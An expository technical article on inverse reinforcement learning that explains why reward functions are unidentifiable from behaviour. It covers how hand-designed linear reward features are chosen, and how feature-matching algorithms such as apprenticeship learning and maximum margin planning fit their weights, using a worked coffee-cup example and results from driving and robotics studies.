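# Hand-designed reward features in inverse reinforcement learning

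## Why inferring a reward from behaviour needs an assumption about its form

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. It represents what they want as a reward function, which gives every situation a number, higher for better. Engineers use IRL when they can show a machine what they want more easily than they can write it down, and driving is the usual example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a driver trades off on a highway, including keeping a safe following distance and a slight preference for the middle lane. Both of them could drive, but they admitted that they could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

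Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not determine the reward. A common way to narrow the choice is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few quantities that a designer picks in advance, such as the length of a route or the time spent close to a person. These quantities are called hand-designed reward features.

### The decision problem behind the behaviour

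IRL takes its picture of the world from reinforcement learning, where the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations that can arise, and a set of actions. Its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state, possibly at random. The value of a policy is the discounted total of reward that it earns on average:

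V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) | π ]

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function R and looks for an optimal policy, one whose value no other policy exceeds. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from optimal behaviour. The learner, which is the system that infers the reward, has every part of the MDP except R. It observes a demonstrator, the person or policy whose behaviour it uses as evidence. In the easy version of the problem the learner sees the demonstrator's whole policy, but in the realistic version it sees only some trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

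A learner could also copy the actions without inferring a reward. The argument for inferring the reward is that it transfers better to a changed environment. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a small change in how noisy the effects of actions are can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it still applies.

### Four routes for a cup of coffee

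Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a room. It can take four routes, and a person shows it which one to take. Length is the number of steps on a route, laptop exposure is the number of steps with the cup above a laptop, and person exposure is the number of steps with the cup close to somebody sitting in the room. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a similar real task, in which a robot learned from demonstrations to hold a cup upright and keep it away from the space above electronics, using about 95 yes-or-no features.

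| Route | Length | Laptop exposure | Person exposure | True total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | −7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 2 | −7 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 4 | −10 |

The demonstrator dislikes all three equally and subtracts one point for each unit of each, which gives the last column. Route B loses the fewest points, so the demonstrator shows the robot B. The learner knows the three middle columns and sees the choice of B, but does not see the last column. Every route ends after a few steps, so the example needs no discounting and sets γ to 1.

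### Why behaviour alone does not fix a reward

If the demonstrator wants nothing, every state has reward 0. All four routes then total 0 and are optimal, so this reward is consistent with the choice of B and would have been consistent with any other choice.

This is a general defect, and it follows from the condition that Ng and Russell found for a reward function to explain a known policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as an inequality that has to hold for every action a:

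(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is a list with one reward per state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, which is the expected discounted reward from following the policy from that state onwards. Multiplying that list by P_π gives the average value of the next state if the demonstrator follows the policy, and multiplying by P_a gives the same for action a. The inequality therefore requires that no other action leads to a higher average next-state value than the policy's action does, in any state.

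A reward of zero in every state is consistent with any policy, because every policy then earns the same total. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Neither does adding a constant to every state's reward, because every possible next state gains the same amount. Amin and Singh give the example of four states with rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). These represent the same incentives, because subtracting 1 from each reward in the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second.

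Adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the task never ends. The cup's journey ends on arrival, so a constant penalty per step lowers the totals of longer routes more. Subtracting one more point per step changes the totals to −11, −12, −12 and −16, which makes A the best route.

In practice, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), a linear program that requires only that the reward be consistent with the demonstrations may return a reward that is the same everywhere, depending on the program's objective or how the solver breaks ties.

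A less obvious freedom is potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, with 0 for states where the task ends. Then add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These additions cancel along a trajectory, because the demonstrator loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. The only term left is −Φ(s₀), for the starting state, which is the same for every route from there. For instance, if one spot halfway over the laptop on route A has a potential of 5, the step onto it gains 5 extra points, the step off it loses 5, and A still totals −7. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other change to the reward except positive rescaling is guaranteed to preserve them unless one assumes more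 about the MDP.

Rescaled and shaped rewards at least lead to the same actions as the original, but other rewards that explain the same behaviour can lead to different actions when the environment changes. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is mildly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path. Both rewards fit the observed policy equally well, and only a grid with different walls, where x is far away and y is close, separates them. Similarly, in the cup example, a reward for moving along the particular strip of floor that B follows explains the choice of B as well as the true reward does, but leads to quite different actions once the furniture is moved.

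### Demonstrators who make mistakes

People do not always pick the best route, so much of the literature models the demonstrator as noisy rather than optimal. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a person picks a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). The rationality coefficient β measures how closely behaviour follows the reward. At β = 0, the person chooses at random and each route has a 25% chance. At β = 1, under the true rewards, the person picks B about 57% of the time, A and C about 21% each, and D about 1%. At β = 3, the share of B rises to about 91%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that applies the same formula to single actions.

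Noise makes the demonstrator more informative. The zero reward now predicts an even split between the routes, so a long run of B's is evidence against it. If the learner knows β, it can also infer how much worse the inferior choices are from how often the demonstrator makes them. If it doesn't know β, it can't determine the reward's scale, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Noise doesn't help the learner detect shaping, which adds the same amount to every route and so cancels out of the choice probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational policy with known β can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it. Such data also don't determine how a reward is divided among an action's possible next states, as long as its average stays the same.

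Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much of the reward remains undetermined for a closely related noisy demonstrator who earns a bonus for varied behaviour. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on state and action consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. In a room with 100 states and 4 actions, a learner that knows the policy perfectly would still have 100 of the reward's numbers left to choose.

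### Features, their span and their totals

A reward feature is a number computed from a state, or from a state and an action, that the reward is allowed to depend on. Write φ(s) for the vector of all the features in state s. The linear assumption is that

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

where the coefficients w are the feature weights. In the cup example d is 3 and the true weights are (−1, −1, −1). Abbeel and Ng scale their features to lie between 0 and 1 and require the sizes of the weights to add up to at most 1. The cup's weights would have to shrink to a third to meet that rule, which costs nothing, since rescaling never changes the best route.

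The feature span is the set of all reward functions that some choice of weights can express. Once the designer fixes the features, the learner searches only this set.

Linearity has a convenient consequence for value. The weights are the same in every state, so they can move outside the sum and the average:

V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) | π ] = E[ Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t) | π ]
  = w·E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) | π ] = w·μ(π)

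The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature. If a policy always takes the same route, μ(π) is that route's row in the table. Route B has (6, 0, 0), so its value is (−1, −1, −1)·(6, 0, 0) = −6. A policy that chooses A or B with equal probability has (5, 1.5, 0) and a value of −6.5, halfway between the values of A and B.

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every reward in the span, even if they do the task differently. A designer who adopts the linear form assumes that everything that could matter about the cup's journey is in three totals per policy. The algorithms that fit the weights compare these totals.

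### What the restriction does

Machine learning researchers call an assumption of this kind an inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which covers any basis for preferring one generalisation to another "other than strict consistency with the instances". In a lecture note on learning concepts from examples, Riddle (1999) observes that a learner with no prior assumptions about its target has no rational basis for classifying a case it has not seen. The algorithm discussed in the note could generalise only because it assumed that the target was a conjunction of conditions.

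The four routes show the same thing in numbers. A learner with no features could give each route any total it liked, for instance 1 for B and 0 for the others, which is the "likes that strip of floor" explanation. Knowing the totals of B and C would then tell it nothing about D. Once the three features are in place, only three weights are free to produce four totals, and the totals have to satisfy

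2 × (total of B) + 3 × (total of D) = 6 × (total of C)

because the rows of the table stand in that relation. The true totals obey it: −12 − 30 = −42. A learner told that B is worth −6 and C is worth −7 can work out that D is worth −10 without ever seeing anyone take D. The strip-of-floor explanation breaks the rule, since 2 + 0 is not 0, and so it drops out. Nobody weighed it against the alternatives and found it implausible. It went when the designer wrote down three column headings, quite possibly without its having crossed the designer's mind.

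The linear form also rules out the shaped reward from route A. That reward gives 5 points for stepping onto a spot above the laptop and subtracts 5 for stepping off it. Both steps have the same features (one unit of length and one of laptop exposure), so no weights can reward one and punish the other. With any feature set, the linear form still allows all weights to be zero, and it allows any positive multiple of weights that work, so those two ambiguities remain.

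Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features helps identify it, but how much depends on the number of features. In a room with 100 states and 4 actions, a fully known noisy policy gives 400 equations. Without features, there are 500 unknowns (400 rewards and 100 state values), 100 more than there are equations. With three features, there are only 103 (three weights and 100 state values). Some equations may be redundant, so having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an exact test for this redundancy when two demonstrators share a reward but act in different environments. They conclude that the reward is easier to identify with fewer features. If the test is passed and no combination of the features is constant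 across all states and actions, the reward can be recovered exactly, including its additive constant.

Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features helps in fitting a model but does not significantly change the problem. This does not hold for three features, but it seems right when there are as many features as the reward has separate numbers (400 in the room above) and no feature is a weighted sum of the others, because weighted sums of the features then include every reward function.

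Linearity is one of several possible biases. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses priors about sparsity and rank, which favour rewards that are simple in other senses. But researchers still regularly use the linear form. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) list the ability to build in such structure as one of IRL's advantages. They prove their statistical guarantees for linear rewards whose features may be hand-designed terms or representations from a pretrained model.

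The restriction rules out true explanations as easily as false ones. If the demonstrator avoided route A because the floor there was wet, and none of the three columns records wetness, the learner will attribute the detour to the laptop no matter how many demonstrations it is given.

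## Choosing the features

A designer can start by listing what people care about in the task. Each item then has to become a number that a computer can calculate from the available data, which usually loses some of the meaning. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors. Their road data didn't measure stress, but it did include the type, speed and number of lanes of every road segment, and the direction of every turn. From these they made 22 features, which count the miles of a route in each category of road and the turns of each kind.

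On trips held out from fitting, the model's best route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's on average, against 72% for a model based on travel time alone. Crude proxies can evidently improve route predictions. But two roads with the same labels get the same reward per mile, so these features can't represent a driver's dislike of one particular bridge.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) started from a similar list of features, including predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit, road type and changes of road name. Because the travel times came from historical traffic, no choice of weights can make the reward favor a detour in response to an accident that morning.

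Driving a car requires different features from choosing its route. In *Driving with Style* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues fitted a linear reward with 12 features for a Volkswagen planner. Seven describe motion, including acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and the gap between actual and target speed. The other five relate to the road, including the car's distance from the lane centre and the kerb. They recorded their drives in static surroundings with object recognition switched off, and none of the features measures the distance to another car. They saw the 12 features as a base to which an engineer would later add more abstract ones, tuned relative to the original set.

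The planner also has to calculate every feature while it is running, before anyone can observe what other people will do next. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) describes a planner that keeps one small vehicle alongside another, and some of its features depend on where the partner is about to go. To fit the weights, the researchers calculated these features from the partner's recorded movements. If they had used predictions, the weights would have reflected the prediction errors as well as the drivers' preferences.

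### States, actions and whole trajectories

Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithms work whether the features depend on states alone or on both states and actions, so the designer can choose between the two based on what people care about.

Features that depend only on the current state can leave out things a driver cares about. The introduction to "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" lists "not changing lanes too often" among a driver's concerns, but none of the 15 features in the paper's highway simulator records a lane change. Five describe the car's position (three lanes, and off the road on either side), and ten describe the distance to the closest car in the same lane. Without discounting, a driver who switches between two lanes every second earns the same lane reward as one who spends the first half of the trip in one lane and the second half in the other.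 To distinguish them, the designer would have to add a feature that equals 1 whenever the action takes the car into a different lane, or store the previous lane in the state.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) chose features that depend only on states for a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. A person demonstrates the task by guiding the arm by hand, and the researchers reasoned that this person cares where the arm goes, not which motor commands take it there. When a person instead corrects the robot by pushing it mid-task, the researchers add a term for the effort of the push, which is a property of an action.

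Some features depend on the whole trajectory. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that drove a car on the Las Vegas Strip. One of its features is the maximum jerk along a proposed trajectory. A second jolt as bad as the first doesn't change the maximum, so this feature isn't a sum over steps and doesn't fit the form R(s) = w·φ(s) unless the state records the worst jolt so far. DriveIRL avoids the problem by scoring complete trajectories.

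Those trajectories still have to be long enough. The side-by-side planner ranks candidate movements over the next three seconds, which is too short for the fit to capture that a pair of vehicles keeps swapping sides or spinning in place, so several of the weights the planner uses differ from the fitted ones.

### The shape of a penalty

Once the designer has decided that the laptop matters, there are several ways to write that down. The cup example counts the steps above the laptop, which makes laptop exposure an indicator: each step contributes 1 or 0. A designer could also use the distance to the laptop, or a capped penalty that grows as the cup gets closer than some radius L and is zero everywhere else:

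max{0, L − distance}

The table gives the value of each encoding at five distances. The indicator switches off at a distance of 2, and the capped penalty uses L = 3.

| Distance from the laptop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator (closer than 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Capped penalty | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The learner can scale a feature or flip its sign, but it can't change the feature's shape. With the indicator, passing just inside the edge of the zone is penalized as much as hovering over the keyboard. With plain distance, moving from 3 to 4 changes the reward as much as moving from 0 to 1, so a robot that has learned to avoid the laptop gets more reward for carrying the coffee along the far wall. The capped penalty avoids both problems, but the designer has to know the radius.

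Bobu and colleagues use a capped penalty for the laptop and plain distance for the table. The table feature suits a person who wants the cup low. The laptop penalty covers a sphere, so passing beside the laptop gets the same penalty as passing over it at the same distance, which doesn't fit someone who worries only about drips from above. The features also don't fit someone who wants the cup kept away from their own body, an example Bobu and colleagues use to show what happens when the features omit something a person cares about.

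The third feature is efficiency, the sum of squared speeds along the trajectory. Squaring penalises uneven motion as well as fast motion. Moving 2 units in each of two steps gives a sum of 4 + 4 = 8, while moving 1 unit and then 3 covers the same distance but gives 1 + 9 = 10.

A designer who doesn't know how the reward should vary with a quantity can divide the quantity's range into bins and give each bin its own indicator. Abbeel and Ng did this with the distance to the closest car, using one bin per car length from −7 to +2. The reward can then rise and fall in any pattern across the bins, but this requires ten weights instead of one. The indicators still can't distinguish distances beyond the last bin. Seven car lengths is roughly 30 metres, and a driver who keeps a two-second gap at the simulator's fixed speed of 25 metres per second is 50 metres behind the next car, which is outside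 the bins.

Even a sensible encoding can fail in some situations. DriveIRL uses time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit something, and ignores collisions more than 4 seconds away. Phan-Minh and colleagues noticed that a car slowly approaching the vehicle ahead can be uncomfortably close and still have a long time to collision, so they added the distance between the two vehicles and both their speeds.

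### What linearity restricts

The reward must be a linear combination of the features, but each feature can be any function the designer chooses, including a highly nonlinear or non-smooth one.

If the only feature is a car's speed v, the reward is w·v, and the best speed is always the fastest or slowest available. No weight makes 20 metres per second better than both 10 and 30. Rosbach and colleagues solved this by building a preferred speed into the feature, which measures the gap between the car's speed and a target. The target may drop to zero at a traffic light. The learned weight then shows how much the gap matters, but not whether the demonstrator would have chosen a different target.

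A designer who would rather infer the target speed can supply both v and v² as features. The reward w₁v + w₂v² peaks at −w₁/(2w₂) whenever w₂ is negative. With weights of 40 and −1, the preferred speed is 20, which scores 400, while speeds of 10 and 30 each score 300. The reward is still linear in the weights, since each weight multiplies one fixed number per state.

An interaction between concerns also needs its own feature. Under the cup's true weights, the penalty is 1 point for an ordinary step, 2 for a step above the laptop, and 2 for a step close to the person. A step that is both above the laptop and close to the person must then have a penalty of 3. But the demonstrator might think the penalty for that step should be 6, because the person could jog the robot's arm. No weights on the three existing features can produce that penalty without changing the others. A fourth feature can,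 if it equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and has a weight of −3.

Ziebart and colleagues wanted to explain why drivers avoid a certain road only at rush hour, or a steep road only in winter, and planned to add time of day and weather to their features. To capture the winter case, the reward needs a feature for steep roads in winter. If steepness and season were separate features, a weight on steepness would penalise the hill in July as well, and a weight on season wouldn't distinguish between the routes a driver could take, since the season is the same for all of them that day.

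If many weights depend on the context, it may be simpler to fit a separate reward for each context. Rosbach and colleagues fitted one reward for straight stretches of road and another for curvy ones, which is equivalent to multiplying all 12 features by an indicator for each type of road and fitting 24 weights.

DriveIRL uses a neural network to learn how its hand-designed features interact, so its reward is not linear in those features. When Phan-Minh and colleagues processed each feature separately and added up the results, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.018. The two networks differed in other ways, so interactions may not account for the whole increase. Motional, the company that developed DriveIRL, kept learned scoring in the later planner described in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In that planner, a tree search proposes safe trajectories and a deep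 network trained by IRL picks the most human-like one.

### How fine to make the features

Abbeel and Ng also tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They divided it into 64 square regions and used one indicator feature per region, which cut the number of unknown rewards from 16,384 to 64. This requires every cell in a region to have the same reward. Their true rewards met that condition because they had generated them region by region, but a designer working on a real floor plan can't be sure the rewards will. At the other extreme, using one feature for every pair of state and action doesn't narrow the choice of reward function at all.

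Google has tried something close to that extreme. Barnes and colleagues compared several rewards in nine metropolitan areas by how often the best route under each reward exactly matched the one a driver took. These are their driving results with their own fitting algorithm. The first row is the hand-tuned system they started from.

| Reward | Number of weights worldwide | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
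| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Linear in the road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One weight per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |

Letting the features combine nonlinearly added less than one percentage point to the linear result, while giving every road its own weight added almost four. The general road features seem to have lacked local information more than flexibility. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives an example from Nottingham, where the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. Drivers kept using the road, and the learner gave that segment a large positive adjustment. Changing the weight on surface or speed limit would also have changed the reward for other roads.

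Giving each road segment its own weight has drawbacks. Google can't train such a reward in one region and use it in another, because a weight for a street in Nottingham gives no information about a street in Manila. The per-segment reward was also much worse than the linear one at assigning probabilities to the routes drivers took, though it was better at picking the single best route. Adding the neural network to the per-segment reward fixed the probabilities and raised exact matches to 50.3%.

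### The price of each extra feature

Abbeel and Ng proved how many demonstrations are enough for a given number of features. Suppose the designer will accept a policy whose value falls short of the demonstrator's by at most ε, and will accept a probability δ of doing worse than that. With k features, m demonstrated trajectories are enough if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The learner estimates each feature expectation by averaging over the m trajectories. All k averages have to be accurate at once, which puts a k inside the logarithm. The k in front of the logarithm comes from comparing policies by the straight-line distance between their vectors of feature expectations. If all k errors are the same size, that distance is √k times as long as it would be with one error alone, so each error has to be √k times smaller. This takes k times as many demonstrations, because sampling error shrinks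 only with the square root of the amount of data.

With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,900 demonstrations for 3 features, 19,200 for 15 and 100,000 for 64. The highest possible value here is 10, so ε = 1 allows a shortfall of a tenth of the maximum. These demonstration counts cover the worst case, so they are a poor guide to how many to collect. Abbeel and Ng imitated five driving styles with their 15 features, using a single two-minute demonstration of each.

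The steep growth in the number of demonstrations also depends on how the distance between feature expectations is measured. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the error in the feature expectations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, k. Because Abbeel and Ng cap the sum of the weights' absolute values at 1, the error in a policy's value can't exceed the largest error in any one feature expectation. A method that controlled only that largest error could drop the leading factor of k from the formula for the number of demonstrations. It would need about 960 demonstrations for 3 features and 1,570 for 64.

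In practice, though, extra features can increase the number of demonstrations a learner needs. In the grid experiment, only about one region in ten had a reward, and the learner needed fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng gave it only the features for those regions.

Another advantage of a short feature list is that people can read the weights. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives interpretability as the reason for choosing a linear cost. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the weight on collisions was −0.08 for a driver who avoided other cars and +0.23 for one who tried to hit them. Weights on different features are harder to compare because their sizes depend on the units. Barnes and colleagues had 360 million weights, too many to read, but they found errors in the map by looking up the largest ones.

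A designer can test whether a feature is worth keeping by removing it and fitting the reward again. Phan-Minh and colleagues did this for each of DriveIRL's six groups of features. Removing time to collision raised the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.055. Removing maximum jerk made the car follow the human driver's path slightly more closely but lowered its safety score, so whether a feature seems useful can depend on the measure. This test covers only features that somebody has already thought of. Software can also construct or select features, but that creates other problems.

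There is a good argument for including a feature when its relevance is uncertain, because more varied demonstrations can settle an uncertain weight but can't make up for a missing feature. This argument holds only if the feature varies across the demonstrations. The drivers in the side-by-side study were almost always cruising, and a fit to typical moments would have assigned no penalty to standing still. The researchers therefore took a quarter of their 900 samples from moments when the vehicle was moving at less than 0.6 metres per second.

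The cup's designer would face the same difficulty with the feature for steps that are both above the laptop and close to the person. None of the four routes has such a step, so the feature would be zero for every route, and the choice of B would be consistent with any weight on it.

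## Fitting the weights by matching feature totals

Once the designer has fixed the features, the learner has to find their weights. Three classic methods compare the demonstrator's feature totals with those of the behaviour that the current weights produce, and use the difference to improve the weights. Many weight vectors usually fit the same demonstrations, and each method selects one differently.

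### A guarantee that doesn't need the true weights

Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy that scores nearly as high as the demonstrator's under the demonstrator's own reward. Feature matching, which means finding a policy whose feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, achieves this even if the learner never identifies the reward.

Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the learner has a policy π whose feature expectations are within a straight-line distance ε of them. Take any weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Then

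|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The left-hand side is the difference in value between the two policies. The first inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) holds because the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, and the second because weights that add up to at most 1 form a vector no longer than 1. The argument never uses the demonstrator's actual weights, so the policy loses at most ε under every reward in the span that meets the size limit. If the true reward lies slightly outside the span, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the gap.

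For instance, a robot that picks A or B by tossing a coin has feature expectations of (5, 1.5, 0). These are 1.80 away from B's (6, 0, 0), so the robot's loss can't exceed 1.80. The worst allowed weights put all the weight on the laptop and make the loss 1.5, while the true weights, scaled down to meet the size limit, make it 0.17.

### The apprenticeship learning algorithm

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing weights and planning with them. They need an estimate of μ_E and a planner that can find the best policy for any weights. The simpler of their two versions, the projection method, works as follows.

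1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations. Call them μ̄.
2. Set w = μ_E − μ̄. Stop if the length of w is at most ε.
3. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s) and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line through μ̄ and the new feature expectations, move μ̄ to the point on the line closest to μ_E, and return to step 2.

Step 2 gives a positive weight to every feature that the demonstrator accumulates more of than the learner, and a negative weight to every feature it accumulates less of. The point μ̄ always corresponds to something the robot could do. If the robot tosses a weighted coin before setting off to choose which of two policies to follow all the way, its feature expectations lie on the line between those of the two policies.

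If the learner in the cup example starts from route A and the size of the weights is not limited, the first weights are the demonstrator's totals, (6, 0, 0), minus A's totals, (4, 3, 0), which gives w = (2, −3, 0). Under these weights B and D tie. If the planner returns D, the closest point to B on the line from A to D is about 45% of the way along, at (4.90, 1.66, 1.79), and the next weights are (1.10, −1.66, −1.79).

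| Route | Total under (2, −3, 0) | Total under (1.10, −1.66, −1.79) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.6 |
| B | 12 | 6.6 |
| C | 10 | 1.9 |
| D | 12 | −0.6 |

The planner now returns B, whose feature totals equal the demonstrator's, so the algorithm stops. The robot takes the right route, but its weight on length is +1.10, while the demonstrator's is −1. The robot's weight is positive because of the earlier comparison with A, which is shorter than B.

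The wrong sign does no harm among these four routes. But if someone moved a table and opened up a ten-step route that avoids both the laptop and the person, the robot would take it, because it scores 11.0 points under the learned weights and B scores 6.6. The demonstrator would give the new route −10 and stay with B. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the policy in the environment where the robot learned it, but not planning with the learned weights in another environment. They wrote that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". This weakens the usual argument that inferring a reward is better than copying actions because a reward transfers to new environments.

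The final weights also depend on how the planner breaks ties and where the algorithm starts. If the planner had broken the tie in favour of B, the algorithm would have stopped at (2, −3, 0), with no weight on the person. Starting from C would have given (1, 0, −2), with no weight on the laptop. All of these weights lead to the same policy, at least if the planner breaks ties the right way.

Abbeel and Ng's other version, the max-margin method, compares the demonstrator with every policy found so far. It chooses the weights, with a length of at most 1, that maximise the margin t in

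w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π_j) + t  for every earlier policy π_j

A support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. After A and D, the max-margin method gives the projection method's weights scaled to length 1, (0.41, −0.62, −0.67), with a margin of 2.68. The methods can differ in later rounds because the projection method stores only one point, μ̄. On a grid with 64 features, the projection method converged slightly faster.

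Geometrically, both methods search for the point closest to μ_E in the convex hull of the policies' feature expectations, the set of all their weighted averages. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues solve this problem with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general optimisation method that also alternates between finding an extreme point and moving towards it.

Abbeel and Ng proved that with k features both versions stop after at most

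O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, because each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, their argument gives about 1,700 rounds for 3 features and 11,000 for 15. These are worst cases, and 30 rounds were enough for their driving simulator, which had 15 features.

The bound assumes an exact planner. In *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, Ambainis and Lim (2025) derived a version for a planner that may fall short of the best policy by some error. Their version replaces ε² in the first denominator with ε² minus that error, so matching the demonstrator to within 0.1 requires a planner error below 0.01.

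The algorithm returns all the policies it has tried, because it guarantees only that at least one of them does nearly as well as the demonstrator, and which one depends on the unknown reward. The designer can inspect them and choose one, or mix them at random so that the average totals come close to μ_E. Abbeel and Ng chose by inspection for their driving styles. When the demonstrator avoided collisions, the learned policy spent 60% of its time in the right lane, as the demonstrator had. The match was looser when the demonstrator tried to hit other cars. That demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%, although they hit other cars about equally often.

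### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted weights that would work on maps outside the training data. Their demonstrations were paths across different terrains, with different starts and goals, and they fitted a single set of weights to all of them.

The method asks for weights that make the demonstrated path y_E better than every other path y, by a margin that grows with how wrong y is. A loss function L(y), which the designer chooses, measures the wrongness. One natural choice counts the places that y visits and the demonstrator didn't. With f(y) for the feature totals of a path, the requirement is

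w·f(y_E) ≥ w·f(y) + L(y)  for every path y

Among the weights that satisfy this, the method takes the shortest vector. If the demonstrations contradict each other and no weights satisfy it, the method trades violations against the length of the vector. For a single demonstration, the simplest form of the objective to minimise is

max over y of [ w·f(y) + L(y) ] − w·f(y_E) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ sets the price of large weights. To evaluate the maximum, the computer runs an ordinary path planner on a map that gives extra reward for departing from the demonstration. If y* is the path it finds, the direction of improvement is

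f(y_E) − f(y*) − λw

This is again the demonstrated totals minus the learner's totals, plus a term that pulls the weights towards zero. The objective has kinks where the best path changes, so the method follows a subgradient, which replaces the gradient at those points.

In the cup example, suppose the designer gives each wrong route a loss of 1. The weights with the smallest norm that satisfy all three requirements are (0.28, −0.15, −0.36), which make B better than A and C by exactly 1 and better than D by 1.4. Their norm is 0.48. The true weights also satisfy the requirements, but their norm is 1.73. The length feature again gets a positive weight.

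If the designer decides that passing close to the person is a worse mistake and raises D's loss to 4, the weights become (0.15, −0.23, −1.00). The weight on person exposure almost triples, even though the demonstration is the same. Arora and Doshi say that margin methods bias the learned reward, and here the bias comes from the loss. Ratliff and colleagues treat the loss as a way for the designer to contribute knowledge, and recommend using it to mark certain choices as poor. Whether this helps depends on whether the designer is right about which mistakes are worse.

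The method did well when the demonstrations were clean. Ratliff and colleagues trained it on a single path across part of a satellite image, with features based on five classes of colour. When the training path followed a road, the planner kept to the road in a different part of the image, and when it ran through trees, the planner stayed among the trees. They also tried copying actions directly, using features from laser scans taken by a helicopter. A classifier predicted the demonstrator's next step correctly 70% to 85% of the time but still produced poor paths, presumably because the first few mistakes take a route off course.

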